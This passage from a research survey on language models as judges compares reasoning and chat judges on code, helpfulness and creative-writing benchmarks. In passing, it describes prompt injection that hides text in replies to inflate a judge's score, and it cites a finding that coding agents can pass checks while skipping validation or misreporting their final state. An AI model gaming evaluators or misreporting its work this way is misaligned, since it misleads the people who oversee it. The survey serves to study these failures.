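The function adds up the first k prices, then moves along the list, adding the next price and dropping the oldest. The loop never reaches the last price, because Python's range stops one short of its second number. Someone skimming the code may miss this, since the method is standard and the last item of a Python list does have the index len(prices) − 1.

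A trace catches the error if the input is well chosen. With prices 5, 1, 2 and 9 and k = 2, the first total is 6. At i = 2 the function adds 2 and drops 5, for a total of 3, so the best total stays at 6. The loop ends there and the function returns 6, but the right answer is 2 + 9 = 11. A trace with prices 9, 5, 1 and 2 would miss the error, because the function returns 14, which is correct.

Models often make mistakes when they trace code. In *ReMind* (2025), five models traced correct programs that they had written, and none got every result right. DeepSeek-V3 was right 85.5% of the time on its own programs but only about half the time on other models' programs, which are what a judge usually reads. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) tested eight older chat models as judges. Even the best, GPT-4, often misjudged whether Java and Python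 functions were correct.

### Reasoning judges against chat judges

*JudgeBench* has only 42 pairs about code. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs built from programming-contest problems. The pairs cover three tasks. In code generation, the judge picks the program that passes all the tests. In code repair, it sees a broken program with its error message and picks the fix that works. In unit test generation, each test is an input with an expected output, and the judge picks the test whose output is right.

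Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the responses, so many of the errors are subtle. General-purpose judges were prompted to solve the problem first. The scores are percentages averaged over both orders of the responses, and guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | Type | Code generation | Code repair | Unit tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
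| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | reasoning | 67.1 | 69.6 | 66.4 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | chat | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | chat | 58.9 | 61.3 | 51.5 | 57.2 |
| Self-Taught-70B | trained for judging | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 56.4 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | trained for judging | 59.5 | 59.3 | 49.2 | 56.0 |

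All 17 reasoning judges averaged above 62%, and the other nine all averaged below 60%. Some of this gap is because most of the reasoning models are newer. The closest comparison is among the three 32-billion-parameter models, which all come from the Qwen2.5 family. The two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, beat the chat model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, by 10.5 and 19.2 points respectively, even though the chat model had extra training on code. Both leads were largest on unit tests, where the judge has no program to read and must work out the right output itself.

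Small reasoning models also beat much larger models trained as judges. Qwen3-8B averaged about nine points more than either 70-billion-parameter judge in the table, though its lead on unit tests was only two to five points. RM-R1-32B, which other researchers made by training R1-Distill-Qwen-32B further for judging, averaged 62.6%, five points below the original. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the added training data contained too little code. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had already found that none of ten models trained as judges could reliably improve generated code by choosing among candidates.

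On the hardest code-generation pairs, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 36.6% and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 41.8%. This gap does not necessarily mean that reasoning hurts when judging difficult code. The researchers defined a pair as hard if most of the top judges got it wrong, and the top judges were reasoning models, so the selection of pairs partly explains low scores for similar judges.

### Order, authorship and ties

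Some judges' accuracy changed by up to 14 points depending on whether the correct response came first or second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favored the second response on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B was more accurate when the correct response came first in code generation but second in code repair, so one fixed adjustment can't correct for the bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the least position bias.

Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. When 12 judges saw only the code, they averaged 79.5% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62.1% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of this difference probably comes from problem difficulty, because a stronger model fails mainly on harder problems. But after Jiang and colleagues adjusted for the average difficulty of each set, the judges' relative standing still changed with the model that wrote the code. They suspect that judges respond partly to coding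 style or formatting. Removing the comments lowered average accuracy by about one percentage point, which could mean that comments help judges follow a program or only that they sound convincing.

Scoring each program separately from 1 to 5 was less accurate than comparing the two. QwQ-32B gave both programs the same score on 47% of pairs. With those ties broken at random, its accuracy would be about 69%, compared with 77% when it judged both programs together.

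### Making the judge trace

A prompt can require a judge to trace the code. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) gave judges two patches (proposed code changes) and asked whether both would produce the same test results. The judges could search the repository and read the tests, but could not run the code or the tests. One prompt did not specify how to reason. The other was a template that required the judge, before answering, to state what each patch changed, trace each test through the code, and predict whether the test would pass.

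In one example, two patches to Django, a web framework, shorten a year to two digits. The first calls `format(self.data.year, "04d")` and keeps the last two characters. With free reasoning, the judge assumed this was Python's built-in `format` and called the patches equivalent. With the template, it looked up the function and found that Django defines its own `format` in that file, which expects a date rather than a number, so the first patch crashes.

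The template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% on 170 deliberately difficult pairs, but used 2.8 times as many steps. In a second test, the judges compared 200 patches by an AI agent with known correct ones. The template raised Opus's accuracy from 87.0% to 93.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 84.5% to 91.5%. In the remaining errors, Opus described a function's behavior without tracing it, inferred a library's behavior from a name, or identified a real difference but treated it as unimportant. These scores probably overstate how well the method would work on new code, which often has neither tests to read nor a correct patch to compare against.

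Longer reasoning does not always make models better at tracing code. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) asked models whether a given path through a Python program was valid or led to a division by zero. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, was right 79.9% of the time, while Qwen3 with thinking turned on was right 53.9% of the time. None of the four reasoning models beat either of the two chat models. However, the researchers had picked those four for their poor performance on an earlier version of the task, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

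### Correct code and good code

Code can pass every test and still be hard to read or change. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, cites a study of C# tasks in which correctness and structural quality had a correlation of only 0.075. A judge that finds bugs well may therefore be no better than other judges at recognizing well-written code.

Programmers also disagree about what good code looks like. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experts to compare pairs of working Python programs that differed in commenting, modularity, complexity or readability. Three experts rated each pair on a six-point scale from strongly preferring one program to strongly preferring the other. Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with the 1.94 expected if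 they had picked ratings uniformly at random.

Reasoning models had no clear advantage on these pairs. When the researchers swapped the order within each pair, GPT-5 mini kept its preference 63% of the time, slightly more often than the chat model Llama 3 70B (55%). R1-Distill-Qwen-14B never kept its preference, because it always chose the same position. On the six-point scale, GPT-5 mini's ratings were further from the experts' average than Llama's (1.85 points against 1.54). The models are unrelated, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

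Other readability results are also discouraging. In one benchmark that *Beyond Passing Tests* covers, language models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. An older program that measures features of the text reached 0.31 for Java.

In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) tested reward models on about 8,900 code preferences. R3-Qwen3-14B, a reward model that reasons before it scores, chose the right program on 56.8% of the correctness pairs and 25.0% of the readability pairs. A score so far below 50% suggests many ties, which Paul and colleagues partly attribute to the coarseness of written scores. The low readability score may therefore reflect the scoring format more than the reasoning. Paul and colleagues' own reward models, which score without writing out reasons, scored up to 87.6% on readability after training on such preferences.

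Giving the judge written standards may only partly solve the problem. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied programmers' real choices, such as which code changes they merged and which answers they voted for. Models trained directly on these choices predicted them better than any combination of programs and written criteria, with a gap of 8–28% depending on the task.

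### What running the code adds

Tests give firm evidence only about the inputs they contain. A test of `best_total` with 9, 5, 1 and 2 would pass. Paul and colleagues add that most real code depends on other code and cannot run alone, and that tests written by language models are often wrong. A judge can consider untested inputs and detect where a program departs from its specification, but style can also bias its verdict. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns of this bias in methods that do not run the code.

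Letting a judge run code can make it more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a survey, cites a system in which a code-execution tool raised the judge's agreement with the reference labels from below 42% to about 72%.

Judges can assess the security of code more accurately when they see what happened in an actual run. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 correctly judged whether code was secure 61.2% of the time from the source code and 88.0% of the time from records of what the program did under attack. Judging from the records is easier because the judge only has to decide whether one particular run was unsafe, but another model must first find an attack that works.

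The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 mini the verdicts as feedback and had it revise its programs over five rounds. When a judge read only the source code, the share of programs it called secure rose by 16 points, but the share that passed hidden tests of function and security didn't rise. When the feedback came from running attacks on the programs, the first share rose by 33 points and the second by 25. A rise in a judge's approval rate is therefore poor evidence that the code is improving.

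Seeing a program's output helps some judges and hurts others. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), users ran programs written by two models and voted for the better program, and judges then tried to predict the votes. Showing the judges outputs such as logs and screenshots raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 54.6% to 63.8% but lowered InternVL3-78B's from 57.3% to 46.8%. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) found in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* that tools for running code and searching the web helped in many cases but not all.

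### Long work by coding agents

A coding agent may read files, run commands and edit a repository over many steps, and a judge may have to assess the whole record. This can be very hard for off-the-shelf models. In *SWE-Critix* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model correctly told successful runs from failed ones only 57% of the time before it was trained for the task, and 78% of the time afterward.

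Ties are a problem here too. When Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash score pairs of runs on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, 27% of the pairs tied. They reduced this by using the probability that the model gave to every possible score:

expected score = sum of (each score × its probability)

Suppose a judge gives one run a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and another run a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4. An ordinary judge reports 5 for both, but the expected scores are 4.9 and 4.6.

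In one task, two agents had to speed up a database query. The successful agent checked its new query against the original on the real database, while the failed agent checked only on a database it had made itself. Over 100 trials, an ordinary five-point judge scored the successful run higher 12 times and gave both runs the same score 88 times. With expected scores on a 20-point scale, the judge scored the successful run higher 77 times and the failed run higher 23 times.

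Using this method to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench V2 from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%, so the method achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, choosing among attempts by three models gave a success rate of 78.2%. The three models averaged 76.1%, and a perfect judge would have reached 84.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a reasoning model, but Kwok and colleagues did not compare it with a chat judge on these tasks, so it is unclear how much its reasoning contributed to the gains.

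A judge can also send a patch back for revision. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*. Their method required no further training and raised success on SWE-bench Verified by 7.0 points for GPT-5 mini and 3.6 for MiniMax-2.5.

Tests do not cover everything that matters about a long run. *AgentLens* (2026) notes that an agent can pass its checks while taking brittle shortcuts, skipping required validation or misreporting the final state. Whether a run did harm is a separate question that depends on a safety standard. People find records of long runs exhausting to grade. In the project's informal trials, a language-model judge seemed to agree with the human graders at least as often as the graders agreed with each other.

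## Judging helpfulness and open-ended replies

Reasoning judges lead chat models on mathematics and code, but they lose most of that lead when the correct answer is whichever of two replies people prefer. They still follow explicit judging instructions more closely than chat models. In some tests, however, they are more easily swayed by replies that are long or full of detail.

### Where helpfulness labels come from

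In some datasets, people rate each reply separately. HelpSteer2's annotators, for example, score helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Other datasets, such as Chatbot Arena, record votes. A language model wrote the labels in UltraFeedback, so a judge's accuracy there measures how closely its judgments match that model's.

People often disagree about which reply is better. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, cite agreement rates of 66% for AlpacaFarm, a set of crowdsourced preferences, and 63% for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. (The figure of over 80% that Zheng and colleagues report for human agreement leaves out ties.)

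In one RewardBench example, a user asks for a reminder in 30 minutes to buy milk. In the first reply, the assistant explains that it has no sense of time and offers help with setting an alarm. In the second, it simply promises the reminder. Cao, Liu and colleagues (*JudgeProfile*, 2026) asked seven people and 21 language-model judges which reply was better. The people split three to four and the judges ten to eleven, yet all seven people agreed that the first reply was more open about the assistant's limits and that the second was more direct. RewardBench labels the first reply as better.

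### One set of judges on both kinds of task

The 21 judges also compared 50,013 pairs of replies from 17 datasets, some labeled by correctness and others by preference. The table shows some of the results. Each cell gives the accuracy of the judge's own verdicts, then the accuracy of verdicts that a formula calculates from the judge's opinions on 87 qualities, such as clarity and factual accuracy.

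| Judge | *JudgeBench* (correctness) | Arena-Expert (human votes) | UltraFeedback (model-written labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.5 → 80.5 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 78.6 → 80.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.9 → 87.0 | 63.3 → 61.5 | 79.8 → 81.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.2 → 66.2 | 59.2 → 57.2 | 73.4 → 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4 → 66.9 | 61.9 → 62.4 | 77.0 → 77.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.4 → 75.3 | 61.0 → 60.6 | 69.4 → 73.8 |
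| Llama-4-Scout | 59.7 → 67.5 | 59.5 → 60.1 | 76.2 → 77.1 |
| Average of all 21 judges | 73.2 → 70.9 | 59.6 → 60.2 | 73.7 → 75.5 |

The *JudgeBench* scores come from 154 test pairs out of 617. The 617 probably combine the benchmark's two sets, which together contain 620 pairs, so these scores are not comparable with scores on the usual 350 pairs.

The judges' own verdicts differ much more in accuracy on *JudgeBench* than on the preference sets. Without the three weakest judges, the scores span 35 points on *JudgeBench*, 11 on Arena-Expert and 10 on UltraFeedback. Kimi-K3 beats Llama-4-Scout by 34 points on *JudgeBench* but by only two on UltraFeedback, and it is half a point behind on Arena-Expert. Arena-Expert may understate the difference between them, since Kimi-K3 leads by 6.1 and 3.5 points on two larger sets of human votes. Even so, a judge's ability to identify correct answers seems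 to be a weak guide to how well it predicts preferences.

The study did not compare thinking on with thinking off, so it cannot show how much of this pattern comes from reasoning. Some judges probably thought before giving their verdicts. Qwen3.5-4B's 81.2% is close to Subramanian's score for the same model with thinking on and far above the score with thinking off, although the pairs were different.

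### What the judges disagree about

To get the second number in each cell, Cao and colleagues asked each judge which reply had more of each quality, once in each order. They recorded +1 for the first reply, −1 for the second, and 0 if the judge saw no difference or changed its answer with the order. They then learned a weight for each quality from three-quarters of a dataset's labels:

probability that the first reply wins = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

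Here each d is one of the judge's recorded answers, each w is the learned weight for that answer, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. Learning the weights doesn't change the judge.

This reweighting raised accuracy by an average of 5.0 points on the 11 preference datasets but lowered it by 2.4 on *JudgeBench*. On preference data, some judges evidently detect the relevant qualities but weight them differently from the people or model that labeled the data. When one answer is correct, replacing a good judge's verdict with a weighted sum of qualities can lose information, as Kimi-K3's 13-point drop suggests. However, the three judges that DeepSeek trained on R1's output gained 12 to 16 points on *JudgeBench*.

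The right weights depend on the dataset. Choosing the longer reply matches 79% of the labels in Nectar, a set of model-written preferences, but only 27% of those in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels depend mainly on correctness. The judges also weight criteria differently. For example, Gemma-3-27B gives empathy more weight than correctness.

Cao and colleagues argue that judges often agree on the qualities of two replies but disagree about which qualities matter. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the qualities. But this figure includes only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer after the order of the replies was swapped. When judges saw the replies in only one order, without this filter, they agreed on qualities no more often than on winners (76.5% versus 76.7%).

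Judges that chose different winners agreed 93% of the time about which reply was more verbose, but only 64% of the time about which was more factually accurate, even though accuracy can be checked. More reasoning might settle some disagreements about facts, but it cannot determine how much a particular group of users values brevity.

Reweighting can also be a practical way to adapt a judge. Cao and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning on four judges. Reweighting did better for all four with 256 labels per dataset, but fine-tuning did better for three of them with all the labels. Using all 87 qualities raised Qwen3.5-27B's overall accuracy from 70.8% to 74.3%, but it takes 174 calls to the judge for each pair. Using only six qualities raised accuracy to 73.3%.

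### The same contrast between DeepSeek-V3 and R1

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-R1 with its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, on four preference datasets and on exam questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. It measures accuracy again before each bias experiment, so it reports several accuracy estimates for each model.

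On the preference datasets, R1 averaged 70% and V3 averaged 71% in the first experiment, while R1 averaged 73% and V3 averaged 68% in the second. On mathematics, R1 scored 92% in the first experiment and 94% in the second, compared with 56% and 60% for V3. R1 led on chemistry by 23 points in the first experiment and 40 in the second. In the second experiment, it led by only two points on history and four on psychology, where the answers depend more on recall.

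The contrast is large, but a model answers the exam questions by choosing among ten options, which is closer to taking a test than to judging another model's work. The study's other pair, Llama 3.3 70B and a version that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, fits the pattern less well. The reasoning version scored six and nine points lower on the preference sets. On mathematics, it scored six points lower in one experiment and 16 points higher in the other.

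### Weighing a single quality

A good judge should be able to change its criterion when asked. To test this, Huang and colleagues selected pairs from HelpSteer2 in which one reply scored higher overall but the other scored higher on one quality. They first asked each judge which reply was better overall, then told it to consider only that quality. The reversal rate measures how often the judge switched as it should:

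reversal rate = pairs on which it chose the overall winner and then switched ÷ pairs on which it chose the overall winner

R1's scores fit a set of 485 pairs. It would then have chosen the overall winner on 357 of them and switched on 340, for a reversal rate of 95.2%. Each cell gives the chat model's score and then the reasoning model's:

| Pair | Overall accuracy | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
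| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 78.2% → 73.6% | 87.8% → 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, QwQ-32B | 71.1% → 76.5% | 83.2% → 91.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Instruct and Thinking | 72.8% → 78.1% | 95.7% → 97.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Instruct and Thinking | 75.9% → 77.9% | 82.5% → 91.2% |

The reversal rate rose in all four pairs. Huang and colleagues report that the reasoning judges repeatedly restated the instruction in their chains of thought and checked their verdicts against it. This may also explain why all the reasoning judges except QwQ-32B resisted prompt injection better than their counterparts. In these attacks, a reply contains hidden text meant to make the judge raise its score.

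Overall accuracy rose in three model pairs and fell for R1. With 485 pairs, an approximate 95% interval for R1's change runs from −10 to +1 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

The labels for overall quality can also favor the less helpful reply. In the example that Huang and colleagues print, the task is to write a Facebook headline advertising a Seattle home. The first reply scores 0 for helpfulness, 0 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 2 for complexity and 4 for verbosity. The second scores 2, 1, 4, 1 and 0. The first is labeled better overall because its scores total 10, while the second's total 8. A judge that chose the more helpful and more correct reply would therefore be marked wrong. If the other labels work the same way, overall accuracy on this set is a poor measure of how well a judge recognizes helpfulness. The reversal rate is more informative because the second prompt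 specifies the quality to compare.

### Length, detail and missed instructions

Huang and colleagues also used two collections of pairs designed to mislead judges, and the results seem to conflict. All four reasoning judges did worse than their siblings on BiasBench but better on LLMBar.

*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) introduced BiasBench, a set of 80 pairs of replies covering six biases. The researchers looked for cases in which judges preferred the wrong reply, guessed the cause, and tested each guess on more examples. All of them had to agree that each pair had an objectively right answer. They found these cases using chat models and models trained for judging, so the selection should not have put reasoning models at a disadvantage.

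R1 scored 65.0% and V3 81.3%, a difference of 13 pairs. Converting the scores for each bias into numbers of correct verdicts shows where two of the reasoning judges lost ground:

| What makes the wrong reply attractive | Pairs | V3 | R1 | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is longer | 17 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| It has more specific details, such as figures or citations | 14 | 13 | 10 | 14 | 11 |
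| It continues the supplied text instead of following the instruction | 12 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| It invents material that the user forgot to supply | 13 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| It answers a question inside the supplied text | 12 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| It repeats familiar knowledge instead of answering precisely | 12 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| All | 80 | 65 | 52 | 66 | 54 |

The newer Qwen3 reasoning judges got only three and four fewer pairs right than their siblings, which could easily be chance. The bias may be weaker in newer models, but 80 pairs are too few to be sure.

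LLMBar's adversarial pairs also make up most of RewardBench's Chat Hard category. In the largest subset, a weak model answers the user's instruction and a stronger source answers a similar but different one. Zeng and colleagues removed most of the pairs that ChatGPT judged correctly, then checked the rest by hand. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of the labels.

R1 scored 79.0% on the adversarial pairs, compared with 76.5% for V3. The gains were larger in the three Qwen comparisons, where scores rose from 67.7% to 79.3%, from 59.3% to 83.1% and from 64.6% to 77.6%. R1 did better than V3 on pairs written by hand or built from instructions that GPT-4 had altered, but it got eight fewer pairs right in the largest subset.

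Huang and colleagues explain both results by the way reasoning judges work through a list of criteria. Suppose a user asks for a one-sentence definition of inflation. One reply gives a correct sentence, and the other gives three paragraphs and an invented statistic. A judge might score the replies out of five like this:

| Criterion | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 3 |
| Depth | 2 | 5 |
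| Examples | 1 | 5 |
| Clarity | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 17 |

The long reply wins because the judge gives it points for things the user didn't want. But if the judge also checks whether each reply follows the instruction, and treats that as decisive, it will choose the short one. Going through criteria can therefore make a judge favor length and detail more, while also making a missed instruction easier to catch.

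Zhang and colleagues found some support for this in their case analysis, where reasoning sometimes led a judge to a worse verdict by bringing in irrelevant considerations. But the explanation fits only part of the BiasBench result. In five of the 13 pairs that R1 lost, the wrong reply continued the supplied text instead of following the instruction, an error that a judge working through criteria should have caught.

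A judge's trust in specific details may also not come from its chain of thought. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four models, including Claude and Qwen models, weighed sources with thinking on and off. Either way, sources with specious numbers influenced the models almost as much as sources with plausible ones. Weighing sources is a different task from comparing replies, but the result suggests that thinking neither causes nor fixes this weakness. R1's larger losses could then come from other differences between its training and V3's.

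### Crowds, experts and position

Wang and colleagues also tested other cues that should not affect a verdict, including a false claim that most people favored the wrong answer. On the preference sets, this claim lowered V3's average accuracy by 33 points and R1's by 21. They conclude that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to this bias. That seems inconsistent with their results, because R1 and the other reasoning model both lost less accuracy than their non-reasoning counterparts, though GPT-4o, a chat model, lost only seven points. On the exam questions, the claim lowered V3's and R1's average accuracy by only two or three points.

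*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), which tested six judges for 12 biases, gives a possible reason for the difference. Replies in preference data tend to be closer in quality, so an irrelevant cue can more easily change the verdict.

A false appeal to an expert had the opposite pattern: it did almost no harm on the preference sets, but on the exam questions it lowered V3's average accuracy by 22 points and R1's by 11. R1 lost three points on mathematics and 17 on history, which again fits the difference between deriving an answer, as in mathematics, and recalling one, as in history.

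Order also affected accuracy more on preferences than on chemistry questions. On the preference sets, R1 averaged 81% accuracy when the better reply came last and 70% when it came first. V3 averaged 89% and 55%, a larger bias. On chemistry questions, moving the right answer from the first option to the last lowered R1's accuracy by one point and V3's by 20.

Wang and colleagues suspected that R1 treats the last reply as the conclusion of a chain of thought. They inserted a phrase between the replies to imitate someone pausing to think, and this shifted R1's verdicts toward the later reply. V3's verdicts shifted similarly, so training to reason may not be the cause.

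Warnings in the prompt reduced some of these biases. On one preference set, the false claim about the majority had lowered R1's accuracy to 50%. A prompt that warned about each bias raised it to 68%, and five worked examples raised it to 75%. The same warnings made almost no difference to R1's position bias.

### Writing a plan before judging

Huang and colleagues propose a method called PlanJudge, which needs no extra training. The judge first receives or writes a plan for evaluating the replies, then follows it to reach a verdict. They tried plans that they had written for each type of task, plans that the judge wrote itself, and a combination of the two. Accuracy on BiasBench:

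| Judge | No plan | Researchers' plan | Judge's own plan | Combined plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.3% | 92.1% | 81.3% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.0% | 75.0% | 81.3% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 82.5% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 93.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 67.5% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 95.0% |

With the combined plan, the reasoning judges did about as well as their sibling models. The plan also raised LLMBar scores by 4 to 10 points and RewardBench scores by 0.4 to 3.4 points.

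Some of the improvement probably comes from hints about the labels. The researchers' plans for RewardBench describe what the better reply usually looks like. For example, the plan for ordinary chat describes the worse reply as typically brief. If the plans for BiasBench were similar, they may have revealed the trap to the judge. The prompt for carrying out a plan also includes an instruction to ignore length, which could help even without a plan. A fair control would use that prompt with the plan removed.

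The judge's own plan is a better test, although the judge still receives a description of the task type. With it, R1 and QwQ-32B each got 13 more pairs right, but V3's score didn't change and Qwen2.5-32B got six fewer right. Planning therefore seems to help the reasoning judges in particular. In the printed prompt, the judge writes its plan from the user's question before seeing the replies, so an impressive reply can't influence its criteria.

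A bad plan could still mislead the judge. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that judges favored replies resembling a supplied reference answer, even when those replies were unsuitable, and that reasoning models depended more on such material. PlanJudge lets the judge include a reference answer in its plan, so when an open-ended request has many good replies, the judge could penalize one for taking a different approach.

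## Judging the quality of writing

A judge comparing two helpful replies can usually find something to check, such as a false claim or a missed instruction. Creative writing has fewer things to check, and researchers can remove most of those. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with WritingPreferenceBench, 1,800 pairs of texts meant to differ only in how well they are written. The 14 off-the-shelf judges it tested did slightly better than guessing on average, and the reasoning models among them did about as well as the others.

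### Removing the checkable faults

Two creative-writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 kinds of writing, from poems and fantasy stories to product manuals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full requests. One request was for a poem about the old refrigerator in a grandmother's kitchen, which no longer works and is used as a cupboard. Twenty models answered each request five times. An automatic filter then discarded about 15% of the texts because they had bad grammar or factual inconsistencies, or ignored the request.

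Eleven trained annotators scored the remaining texts from 0 (incoherent) to 3 (good enough to publish). Ying and colleagues kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least a point and the lengths were not too different. Without ties, the first condition is always met, because two of any three annotators must agree on which text is better. The score gap is more demanding. On average, the preferred English text scored 2.9 and the other 1.6.

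If a reasoning judge beats a chat model on ordinary preferences, it may be better at subjective judgment, or it may only have detected a mistake in the worse reply. Removing mistakes from both texts rules out the second explanation.

The test has some flaws. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer (962 and 792). Some bad texts also seem to have passed the filter. If the scores are whole numbers, their means and standard deviations imply that about 3% of the rejected English texts and 11% of the rejected Chinese ones scored 0. Such texts should be easy to reject, so they can't explain why the judges did badly.

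### What the off-the-shelf judges scored

Each judge saw both texts and had to choose by creativity, style and emotional resonance. The table shows eight of the 14 judges and the average of all of them:

| Judge | Type | English (1,200 pairs) | Chinese (600 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | chat | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking on | reasoning | 61.0% | 56.0% |
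| Doubao-1.6-thinking | reasoning | 58.9% | 54.2% |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 56.6% | 43.5% |
| Doubao-1.5-Lite | chat | 53.7% | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 49.3% | 52.0% |
| o3, high effort | reasoning | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| Average of all 14 | | 55.5% | 52.0% |

Guessing on 1,200 pairs would usually give a score between about 47% and 53%. Nine of the 14 judges scored higher than that in English, so Ying and colleagues underrate some of the judges when they call the average over both languages, 53.9%, statistically indistinguishable from chance. On the Chinese pairs, o3 scored well below chance, which means it tended to choose the texts that the annotators liked less.

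They also report a correlation of only 0.08 between reasoning and accuracy, but they class Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and R1, which all reason, as standard models. When those three are counted as reasoning models, the eight reasoning judges average 56.6% in English and the other six average 54.0%, which is still a small difference.

The larger problem is that few of these models are matched pairs that differ only in reasoning. Within the Doubao 1.6 series, the thinking model beat the lighter "flash" model by 9.6 points in English and 8.4 in Chinese, but the two also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not be the cause of the gap.

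Scores varied a lot by genre. On English poetry, o3 agreed with the annotators on 18 of 25 pairs, but on English scripts it agreed on only 5 of 23. Small samples explain some of this variation, but 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% on scripts, so the judges apparently share preferences about scripts that differ from the annotators'. Only four people annotated the English texts, so other readers might agree with the judges.

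### One model with thinking on and off

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, compare the same model with thinking on and off, which the original study did not do. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, includes 263 pairs of outputs in both English and Chinese, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. Turning thinking on raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 61.6% to 63.9%, and from 60.7% to 63.7% when the prompt included written criteria.

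The first gain amounts to 12 more correct verdicts out of 526, which could be chance. Thinking also made the judge more sensitive to the order of the texts. In the table, the last column subtracts half the flip rate from the accuracy to estimate how often a judge was right in both orders:

| Judge | Accuracy, both orders averaged | Verdict flipped after a swap | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
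| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 63.9% | 21.3% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 61.6% | 16.0% | 54% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 12% |

Under the stricter rule, the gain from thinking disappears. The best estimate for this model is therefore that thinking makes little or no difference to how well it judges creative writing. The other rows can't be used to assess the effect of reasoning, because Chen, Dong and colleagues specify the thinking setting only for Qwen3-32B.

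Written criteria made little difference on creative writing either. Accuracy averaged about 58% across the eight judges with or without them. On a set of research reports, such criteria raised average accuracy from 55% to 71%. Annotators had scored those reports on qualities such as coverage and readability, which are easier to describe than what makes a story good.

### A trained judge that reasons

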